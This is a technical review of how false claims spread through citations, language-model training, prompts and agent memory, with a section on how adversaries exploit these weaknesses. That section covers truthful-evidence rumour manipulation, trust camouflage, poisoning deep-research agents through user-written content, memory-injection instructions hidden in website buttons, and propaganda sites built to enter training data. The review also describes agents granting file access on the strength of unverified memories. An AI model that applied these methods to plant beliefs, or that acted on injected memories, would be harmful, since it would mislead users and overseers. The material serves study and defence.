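Inclusion body myositis is a disease that weakens muscles. Many researchers came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this belief spread through 242 papers and the 675 citations that accompanied their statements about it.

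Only ten of the papers that drew citations had original data on whether the muscle fibres contain β amyloid or its precursors. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. For example, three independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than the researchers.

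Greenberg gives names to the ways in which authors distorted the evidence.

| Mechanism | What authors did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored papers that conflicted with the claim | Six critical papers received 6% of the citations to original data |
| Amplification | Cited reviews and other papers that had no data on the claim | 95% of citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
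| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became a statement that β amyloid appears first |
| Dead-end citation | Cited papers that did not address the point | 9 of 37 citations on whether β amyloid appears early |
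| Back-door invention | Cited abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

A citation path is a chain of citations from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Most of the growth came from papers that added no data, so counting each path as a separate confirmation would have been badly misleading. An AI agent's memory can go wrong in a similar way when the agent records unconfirmed proposals as facts.

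Authors left out the critical findings, which no paper had refuted. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

Greenberg studied belief in the claim, not whether it was true. In *Florbetapir positron emission tomography*, Lilleker, Hodgson and colleagues (2019) later reported identifying muscle amyloid in patients with the disease, so the claim may be at least partly right. The citations were still a poor measure of the evidence for it.

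Other fields have similar biases, though some are smaller. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies, most of them about removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. One paper in the network questioned the operation's effectiveness and received only two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that, in research on the chemical bisphenol A, papers that found harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

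### The inventor of the toaster

In circular reporting, a claim returns to its author as apparent confirmation. In February 2012, a student named Alex edited Wikipedia's toaster article to name a friend, Alan MacMasters, as the inventor of the toaster. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes how the Daily Mirror repeated the claim and Alex then wrote an article about the fictional Scottish scientist. He kept inventing details. When news outlets and others repeated them, he said, "I would cite them, and they would become fact."

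More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor of the electric toaster, and a Scottish government website listed the toaster as an example of the nation's inventiveness. Wikipedia's rule that editors should cite published sources did not expose the error, because published sources now supported the claim. They had all taken it, directly or indirectly, from Wikipedia, so their agreement added no evidence.

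The hoax lasted until 2022, when a 15-year-old noticed that MacMasters' portrait looked edited and said so on an online forum. Wikipedia's editors heard of this and nominated the article for deletion in less than a day. The article and its references agreed with one another, but readers could check the photograph without relying on either.

### Scattered and consistent errors in training

Reputation and convenience also affect what people cite, so these cases cannot isolate the effect of consistency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, isolated it by training small language models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the main training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the mistakes were random, while in the other each type of problem had a single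 false rule that produced all its mistakes. The second version is a concrete case of the alternative-systems objection, because it contains two consistent bodies of mathematics that appear equally often.

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This favours the right answer whenever the mistakes can take several forms. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The right answer wins every comparison, even though the model has no preference for it over error. Krestnikov instead adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

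share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

A model with no preference scores 50%, however many wrong answers there are.

In a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the right answer's share against random errors was 59.0%. The share would have been 77.6% if only the one wrong answer in the training text were counted, and the usual test gave 87.4%. Against a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long. A second body of training text, from a different generator, gave 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a consistent false rule. Training therefore reduced random errors by only about nine percentage points and did not reduce consistent errors at all.

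Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for right answers over random errors on the main text. However, the measure understates how well small models do. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no false rule, the right answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million.

Models with 86 million parameters also solved more test problems when trained with random errors (52.8%) than with consistent errors (35.5%). Some of this gap could arise without any preference for truth, because a model that picks its most likely answer is right more often when the probability of a wrong answer is split among many forms.

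Models prefer a consistent error more often when it is more common. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20, in 90%. When the errors were random instead, with four for every correct solution, the correct answer's share was still 36.1%, above the 20% that frequency alone would give.

### Is it compression?

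Krestnikov expected compression to explain the difference. Training a model to predict text amounts to finding a short description of that text. A single false rule can be described briefly, while random errors need a separate entry for each problem. If compression were the mechanism, models should also resist a complicated false rule more than a simple one.

Two experiments failed to show this. One chose at random among several false rules for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the score on the usual test from 47% to 79%, but the right answer's share of the probability stayed at 48%. The score rose only because the false solutions' probability was split between two forms.

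The other experiment used a rule that added a number from a fixed table to a product, so a longer table made the rule longer to describe. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong answer in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the possible wrong answers. Models that had not learned the longer table spread their probability over several of its entries, which raised the right answer's share against the single wrong answer.

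The one-entry table is also an exception to the main result. Although it is a consistent false rule, the right answer's share was above 50% at every model size. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest of the working correct. Those correct steps may have weakened the rule's effect, but Krestnikov has not tested an explanation.

A further experiment suggests that predictability matters. Krestnikov kept the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed only the method of choosing among them for the training text.

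| How the text chose the wrong answer | Right answer's share | Model sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% | 418 million to 3.08 billion |
| By a formula that the models did not learn | 53.2–56.1% | 418 million to 3.08 billion |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers in the problem | 47.6–49.2% | 418 and 474 million |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% | 418 million to 3.08 billion |

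Errors produced by a perfectly regular formula that the models could not learn had much the same effect as random errors. When the models could learn to predict the error, the right answer lost its advantage, but they did not come to prefer the false answer. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the last digit selected. The low share might reflect uncertainty about the mathematics rather than a shift towards the false system, and the training texts also contained different problems.

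These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and mathematics has unusually clear answers. But Krestnikov also found that consistently replacing a word in Wikipedia text, such as changing every "France" to "Japan", left small models with no preference for the original. The results concern training, so they apply more directly to a model's weights than to a document collection or an agent's memory.

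### Implanting false facts

Much larger models can also learn a false claim from documents that agree with one another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not*. For each one, they started with a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

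They tested how deeply the model held each claim in three ways:

- **Use:** After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, does the model use that figure in code for a smart oven or in an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs?
- **Resistance:** Does it keep the claim when told that its training contained something false, or when a second model argues against the claim for four turns?
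- **Internal representation:** Can a simple classifier, called a probe, tell the false claim from true ones by reading the model's internal activity?

Models often used a claim stated in the prompt but tended to abandon it when challenged. They usually kept claims from the synthetic documents under challenge, and longer reasoning did little to change this. In one case, a model recalled that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

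Plausibility made a large difference.

| Type of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Probes detected none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived challenge, but probes detected it |
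| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge |

The probe tests used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim predicted much of the variation in how well the training worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Most claims took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Less plausible claims needed a greater variety of documents. For one of the obvious errors, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 reduced the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

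Slocum and colleagues also found that making the documents more consistent with the false world strengthened the models' belief considerably. It made no difference whether the documents were attributed to famous institutions, fictional ones or none.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that training models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe it. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents came from a supposedly unreliable source. When specific corrections were added, such as the name of the real winner of a race, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%. A designer who trains a model on a store's contents therefore cannot rely on labels such as "disputed" to keep the model from believing false claims.

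A developer can also train a model to treat claims in its prompt much like beliefs learned in training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. When they put new false facts there, 86% of the trained model's answers acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9% of the original model's. The trained model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than models gave up beliefs from training on a single fact. When the original model went along with a fact in the prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from. That habit is worth keeping in an assistant that reads its memories from the prompt.

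In all this work, "belief" mainly means that a model answers and acts as if the claim were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that the model may be playing a role, or may hold the claim only in some contexts. The gravity example is consistent with this concern, because the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

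### When the true claim is the misfit

Suppose the project never left PostgreSQL, but the assistant accepted the web page and stored "the project uses MongoDB" without recording the source. During the next week it infers four more memories from this claim:

1. The project needs the MongoDB driver.
2. Developers should write queries in MongoDB's query language.
3. Backups should use mongodump, MongoDB's backup tool.
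4. New kinds of record do not need a table definition.

Then a maintainer writes that the project uses PostgreSQL. This is true, but it now contradicts the claim that explains four other memories.

Thagard and Verbeurgt's method can score the options. In this example, each link between the MongoDB claim and a memory that depends on it has a weight of 1, as does the link between the PostgreSQL claim and the maintainer's message. The contradiction between the two claims has a weight of 2. The assistant accepts that it has received the message, whatever it concludes about the database.

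| Dependent memories | Refuse the correction | Replace only the MongoDB claim | Replace it and drop all dependent memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

On the first day, replacing the MongoDB claim gives a more coherent set of memories than refusing the correction. Once two other memories depend on the claim, refusing the correction gives the more coherent set, because those memories fit the false claim. The evidence about the database has not changed.

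Dropping the whole group always scores highest, because two linked claims satisfy their constraint if the assistant rejects both. The assistant will miss this option if it judges only the new claim or considers one replacement at a time. With four dependent memories, the score first falls from 6 to 3 and does not exceed 6 until the assistant has dropped all four.

Checking every combination of claims would find the best one in a store this small. Even this check fails if the assistant gives its own memories extra weight, as Thagard's algorithm does for observations. If each of the five stored claims receives more than 0.2 in extra weight, keeping all five scores highest. Making repeatedly confirmed facts harder to overwrite can therefore protect an error when all the confirmations came from the error itself.

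The same problem appears in a probability calculation that starts with the earlier 0.05 chance of a move, a page with a likelihood ratio of 9, and a maintainer who is right 99 times in 100. If the assistant wrongly treats the four memories as independent reports, each with the same likelihood ratio as the page, it will still give MongoDB a probability of 0.97 after reading the maintainer's message. The assistant would have inferred those memories whether or not the page was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the correct probability is about 0.005.

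If the assistant had recorded the MongoDB claim as the reason for all four memories, a truth-maintenance system would withdraw them along with the claim. Without those records, the assistant needs evidence from outside the group, such as the result of trying to connect to the database. The MongoDB driver will fail to connect to a PostgreSQL server. Even then, an assistant that judges claims only by how well they fit its existing memories might conclude that the MongoDB server is down, and store that as a fifth memory.

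## What language models go by when claims conflict

If an assistant has no admission rule, its language model determines which claim to accept. If the model reads the PostgreSQL note and the MongoDB page together, its choice may depend on the sources, the wording, or something that isn't evidence, such as how often each claim appears.

### Two tables that disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used fictional people, buildings and organisations, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each of the 7,440 conflict pairs consisted of two tables about the same entity that differed in one value, such as a date of birth. Both values were equally plausible, so the models had little basis for choosing between them except the sources. The sources, also invented, were government agencies,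 newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

The experimenters measured how much the sources changed the model's answer:

preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives PostgreSQL a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 62% when a government agency supports PostgreSQL and a social media user supports MongoDB, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference the model already had for either value. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option because of its position.

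Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals (named people and social media users) last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When the experimenters added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the two values without enough information to decide between them, so an assistant that behaves this way will seldom defer a claim.

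This ranking is based on assumptions about types of source rather than on how accurate the sources have been. A civil registry is probably a good source for dates of birth, but a government agency may know less about a software project's database than a stranger who works on the project.

### Repeating a claim

The experimenters then gave the social media users' value extra support in three ways, while a government agency supported the other value.

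| Support for the social media value | Average change in preference | Source the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users, both named above one table | 6.2 points | Government |

Showing one user's table twice adds no evidence, while attributing one table to two users provides the same evidence as showing a table for each. A reader who counted sources would ignore the copy and treat the other two cases alike, but the models seem to respond mainly to how often the text appears. In training, models more readily adopt false claims that are consistent with one another, but in a prompt, repeating a claim can be enough to sway them. If the assistant's index contained the MongoDB page twice, the assistant might favor that page over the project's own documentation.

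Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training objective also kept the copy's other answers close to the original's.

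Fine-tuning, together with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction, from 45.9 points to 9.55, came in tests of a government table against a repeated table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The training used only newspapers and named individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source. But the experimenters fine-tuned only one small model. Exact copies are also easy for a program to remove, while real pages often repeat one another in different words.

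### Recognising a good source

Telling a careful newspaper from a careless one is harder than telling a registry from a stranger. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this harder task in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 132 real news sites and 13 models, the most recent being GPT-5. The experimenters asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular site gave a certain figure, and asked again.

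A model that used reliability well would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. When the claim was the same and only the site differed, the models did this 51 or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards accurate figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

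Part of the problem is that models lack enough information about the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate the sites, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an index that combines several outside ratings. Yao and colleagues found closer agreement using five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but they compared the ratings with PageRank, so their result shows only that models can identify prominent sites. When these models scored several sites together, showing them text from the pages generally made the ratings worse. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63. It therefore seems better to have a model rate a source before showing it the content.

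The models also did not consistently change their answers more for sites they had rated highly. The correlation between their ratings and the size of the change was 0.46. A separate filtering step avoids this problem by removing documents before the model answers. In Yao and colleagues' test of 120 yes/no questions, Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly when it read all ten retrieved documents, 52% when it read only the one it rated most relevant, and 77% when it read only the one from the site it rated most authoritative. Filtering by authority also worked better than filtering by relevance for the other four models.

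Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they act on when a source contradicts itself. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. In some versions, one source described a plausible method but reported a statistically impossible result, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, however, adding impossible statistics to the method description increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval suspicious but still gave the source significant weight.

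Telling the models to check the statistics did not fix this, because the models that came to trust the impossible figures less also trusted valid figures less. Letting a model decide which claims to admit therefore does not guarantee even a basic consistency check.

### How many peers it takes

An agent that works with other agents also learns what they believe. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how many peers must endorse a claim before an agent adopts it. The claims were forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted the forecast, and the model answered ADOPT or DECLINE. The adoption threshold is the number of endorsements at which the probability of ADOPT reaches 50%.

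The threshold for adopting a plausible forecast was 3 endorsements from professional meteorologists, or 9.4 from people known for spreading rumours. The fraction comes from interpolating between whole numbers of peers. Less plausible forecasts needed more endorsements. The agent's assigned personality mattered even more: a "credulous" agent adopted a claim after one endorsement, while a "hardened" one never did.

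Banerjee and Moghaddas then linked 30 agents in a network, with each agent responding to its neighbours' beliefs. They raised the share of agents that could never abandon the claim from zero to 40%, then lowered it to zero again. The network reached full agreement as the share rose and stayed there as it fell, even for a forecast of 45°C. By the end, the agents' only support for the forecast was one another's acceptance of it. The prompts did not state where the neighbours had got the belief, so the agents could not discount beliefs copied from other agents. A truth-maintenance system would have withdrawn a forecast with only this circular support.

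The main model had only 3 billion parameters. A second model, with 7 billion, gave similar results but discounted unreliable sources more heavily, almost never adopting claims they endorsed.

### Is heeding a source a form of coherence?

Banerjee and Moghaddas propose that plausibility, source and disposition all act through one quantity, the claim's coherence with the agent's prior beliefs. They measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three forecasts, three types of source and three dispositions. A single dimension accounted for 98% of the variation they analysed, and a model that added the three effects together explained 92% of the variation in thresholds.

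Some of their evidence supports this reading. Telling the agent that Boston was having a record heat wave raised the threshold for 22°C. Telling it that a group of forecasters was almost always right lowered the threshold for claims from that group. Lehrer's coherentism would predict the second result, since trust in a source can itself belong to the system of beliefs.

The single dimension is much weaker evidence, because a reasoner that kept fit and source entirely separate could produce it too. Bayes' rule keeps them separate, as prior odds and likelihood ratio, and if the peers are independent, the number needed to reach even odds is

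peers needed = log(1 / prior odds) / log(likelihood ratio)

| Prior probability of the claim | Ratio of 9 per peer | Ratio of 3 per peer | Ratio of 2 per peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.005 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

Each threshold in the lower row is about 1.8 times the one above it, so one dimension accounts for all the variation. Subtracting each claim's average first, as Banerjee and Moghaddas do, does not change this. The same analysis would yield a single dimension if implausibility and a bad source each added a fixed number of peers for unrelated reasons.

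The effect of disposition fits the coherence interpretation least well. "Peer opinion barely affects you" is an instruction about how to weigh evidence, so a weather forecast neither fits nor contradicts it. The experiment also presented one claim at a time, with no rival claim to compare.

A stricter test would check whether a source's influence depends on what it claims. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) examines how the effect of a source label reverses with the content of the statement. A fixed credibility bonus for each source cannot produce this reversal. Coherentism could still explain it, because a system may include beliefs about which subjects each source understands. But if every response to a source counts as coherence, the theory no longer predicts how an agent will respond.

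A designer still needs to separate coherence from source reliability. The statement that forecasters are almost always right moved the threshold whether or not it was true, and only checking past forecasts could show whether it was true.

### Hearsay that becomes fact

Some memory products have a language model rewrite conversations as short facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two such products, mem0 and LangMem, a chatty message that mentioned in passing that "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." An agent that controlled access to files then used this memory to approve Alice's requests, although she was only allowed to view files.

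Kwon put different versions of the claim directly into the agents' prompts to find out what they responded to. The table shows how often three of the five models wrongly granted access. An agent that treats the claim as fact would do so for 81% of requests rather than 100%, because the other requests did not lead to a wrong grant even then.

| Version of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
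|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour has it that Alice is an admin | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 68% |

Kwon concludes that agents follow the confidence of the wording rather than the source. The design limits this conclusion, because a bare assertion already produced the highest possible rate, so a better source could not raise it. Attributing the claim to an ordinary user hardly lowered trust, except in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rate fell to 47%. Sources did matter when there was a rival claim. Three models that could also see an official directory followed it and made no wrong grants.

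The same failure can occur without a false report. In some of Kwon's test conversations, Alice really had become an admin but later lost the role in a session that never reached the memory product. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction was in the same conversation, both products updated the memory and the agent wrongly granted no requests.

Adding an "unverified" label to the stored fact worked unreliably. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but it also made agents refer every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. Telling the model that writes the memories to preserve any hedge from the original worked better. This cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% without weakening statements the user had made confidently. In the database case, the assistant should store "a web page states that the project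 has moved, but nobody has confirmed it". Storing "The project reportedly uses MongoDB" would probably work no better than a flat assertion.

### Evidence from newer models

More capable models seem to handle hearsay better. In Kwon's tests of three hearsay phrasings, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted access 5% of the time, compared with 27 to 54% for the five main models.

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in five languages. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly switched to a wrong option after reading that someone else had chosen it. Overall, the models switched in 41.1% of cases when told that a subject expert had chosen the wrong option, and in 12.5% when told that most people had. They also varied the source's stated accuracy.

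| Model | Switched when source was right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching was sometimes the right choice, because the models answered only about 49% of the questions correctly without help, and a source that is right 90% of the time is usually worth following. By that standard, GPT-5.4 may switch too rarely. Qwen3-32B's responses are the hardest to defend, because it followed reliable and unreliable sources about equally often. The experimenters turned off extended reasoning where they could, and the models might do better with it.

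Other experiments find that models respond to a source's stated track record, but imperfectly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow a false claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rises, and are especially likely to follow one presented as the official output of a lookup tool. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time.

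In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested 15 model configurations, including the most recent models in this research, GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model estimated the probability that a statement about an everyday scene was true, before and after reading one new sentence. On average, the new sentence moved the estimate 16 to 29 points in the right direction. Introducing it with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations, including those three models. These models therefore discount hearsay, but only a little. The test data do not show how large the discount should be.

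A model can also choose well between two claims without telling the user that they conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that five frontier models varied widely in how openly they reported a conflict between a document and their own knowledge.

No published results seem to show how the frontier models of late 2026 respond to a repeated claim, or how many endorsements it takes for them to adopt a claim. A designer can run a simple version of the repetition test by indexing the MongoDB page twice and checking whether the assistant's answer changes.

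## How adversaries exploit each criterion

An attacker can get an assistant to store a false claim, such as "the project uses MongoDB", without breaking into its memory store. The claim will pass a coherence check if it fits the assistant's other memories, and a reliability check if it seems to come from a good source.

### A false connection between true facts

Suppose the assistant reads three accurate posts reporting that the project's backup job failed on Tuesday, that two of its maintainers went to a MongoDB conference, and that somebody is rewriting the database documentation. None mentions a move to MongoDB, but a move would explain all three.

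Thagard and Verbeurgt's method can pick the wrong claim here. The move explains the three posts, while the PostgreSQL note explains only an older memory that developers write queries in SQL. If each link between a claim and something it explains has a weight of 1, and each conflict has a weight of 2, accepting the move scores 5 and keeping the note scores 3. If the assistant also includes a separate, ordinary explanation for each post, such as a full disk for the failed backup, keeping the note scores 12 and accepting the move scores 11. The attack therefore works only if the assistant leaves out the ordinary explanations.

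*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of deception with 1,090 false or unverified rumours about six events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, a language model arranged accurate reports into a series of posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it. Agents based on 14 models then judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

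Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts reported that police officer Ahmed Merabet was present when the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo began, and that he later died. An agent accepted that he was the first victim, although neither fact establishes the order of the deaths. Checking each post separately would have revealed nothing false.

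Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. When five agents voted, the majority still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw the posts and all five agents' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The five agents had all read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

The judge was a small open-weight model, and most of the other models were older, such as GPT-4.1, so current models may do better. Some agents may also have believed a rumour before they read the posts.

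### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues looked for signs of deception in how strongly each post influenced a model. Removing the most influential post reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of cases on average, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But posts that really established a claim produced similar patterns, so strong influence is not a sign of deception.

Their monitor instead uses a language model to sort the posts into those that would establish the claim if accurate and those that only make it plausible, undermine it or have no bearing on it. It raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none would establish it. The monitor flagged 91.1% of the deceptive series and 4.4% of ordinary reports in date order. When four models received these warnings and could answer "uncertain", their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

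These gains are less impressive than they look. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the models scored 68.3% to 76.8% in a version with fictional names, and each scored lower in the original. The "uncertain" option was also new, so the warnings may not account for all of the improvement.

The monitor found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, partly because it requires a single post to establish each claim. Two altitude readings can together show that a plane descended quickly, even if neither does alone. Strictly requiring direct support therefore excludes many true claims, as ConsistencyGate did when it rejected true facts that were not stated outright in its memory.

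### Earning trust and then spending it

An attacker can also build a good record with accurate claims and then use that record to get a false claim accepted. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls this trust camouflage.

Suppose a site gets 90 easy claims right. To smooth the site's record, the designer adds ten imaginary claims, seven of them true, and estimates its accuracy at 97%. The site then falsely reports that a project has changed databases, which had a prior probability of 0.05. It makes the same false report about other projects, and the designer catches each one before the next arrives.

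| False report | Site's estimated accuracy | Probability the assistant gives the report |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.0% | 0.63 |
| Second | 96.0% | 0.56 |
| Third | 95.1% | 0.51 |
| Fourth | 94.2% | 0.46 |

A site could build a good record by being honest about 90 easy claims, and also publish three false reports about database moves. A rule that used this record to estimate probabilities, and admitted claims above 0.5, would admit all three false reports. The record is misleading because the site chose which claims to be honest about. A separate record for claims about database moves would help, since the 90 easy claims would not count towards it.

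*To trust or not to trust* recommends checking each message as well as keeping a record of each agent's behaviour, and reports that even short bursts of malicious messages show up in the record. The record should work against an agent that lies often, but a single important lie could do its damage before the record changes.

Truth discovery algorithms have a similar weakness. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) considers malicious workers whose answers are weighted by the same method as everyone else's. Because the weights depend on agreement, a malicious worker can gain influence by agreeing with others on questions the attacker doesn't care about.

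### Borrowing another source's reputation

Building a record of reliability takes time, but an attacker who takes over a trusted site gets its record immediately. Often a takeover isn't necessary, because many well-regarded sites let anyone add content.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web and write reports with citations. The agents often used the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles for many questions on a topic. In a simulation that left the real web unchanged, the researchers altered the search summary of one such page by adding about 13 words that promoted an invented product or business. When a search returned the altered summary, 38 to 51% of the final reports mentioned the invented item, depending on which of three systems wrote them.

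Screening the text didn't work because the added sentences were more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter for odd writing would have removed the genuine ones. Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack, but reduced one system's sources per question from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model's average rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues think such ratings don't capture the value of first-hand experience.

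Rating individual authors instead of whole sites would prevent a new commenter from inheriting the site's track record, but it would not catch every impostor. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor who created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, where they went undiscovered for more than a decade.

Impersonation relies on a source seeming familiar. Lawfare describes "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post", Russian propaganda sites with names like those of American local newspapers. A rule that looks up a site's exact address would treat them as sources with no record, but a model that treats newspapers in general as reliable might accept their claims immediately. In a July 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ten leading chatbots repeated claims linked to the same Russian operation 31.75% of the time.

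Some companies have tried to write themselves into an assistant's memory as trusted sources. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 such attempts by 31 companies, which had hidden the instructions behind website buttons that offered an AI summary. All were real businesses, and free tools made the method easy to use. The attempts' success varied between assistants and over time. A memory entry that lists a company as trusted would be especially useful to an attacker under Lehrer's version of coherentism, because the assistant could use it to answer later objections to the company's claims.

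### Websites written for crawlers

In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network, now known as the Pravda network, of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to get into the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. TildeOpen's developers excluded the network from their own model's training data. A rule that counts agreeing pages would be easy for such a network to exploit, because one organisation can produce as many pages as it likes.

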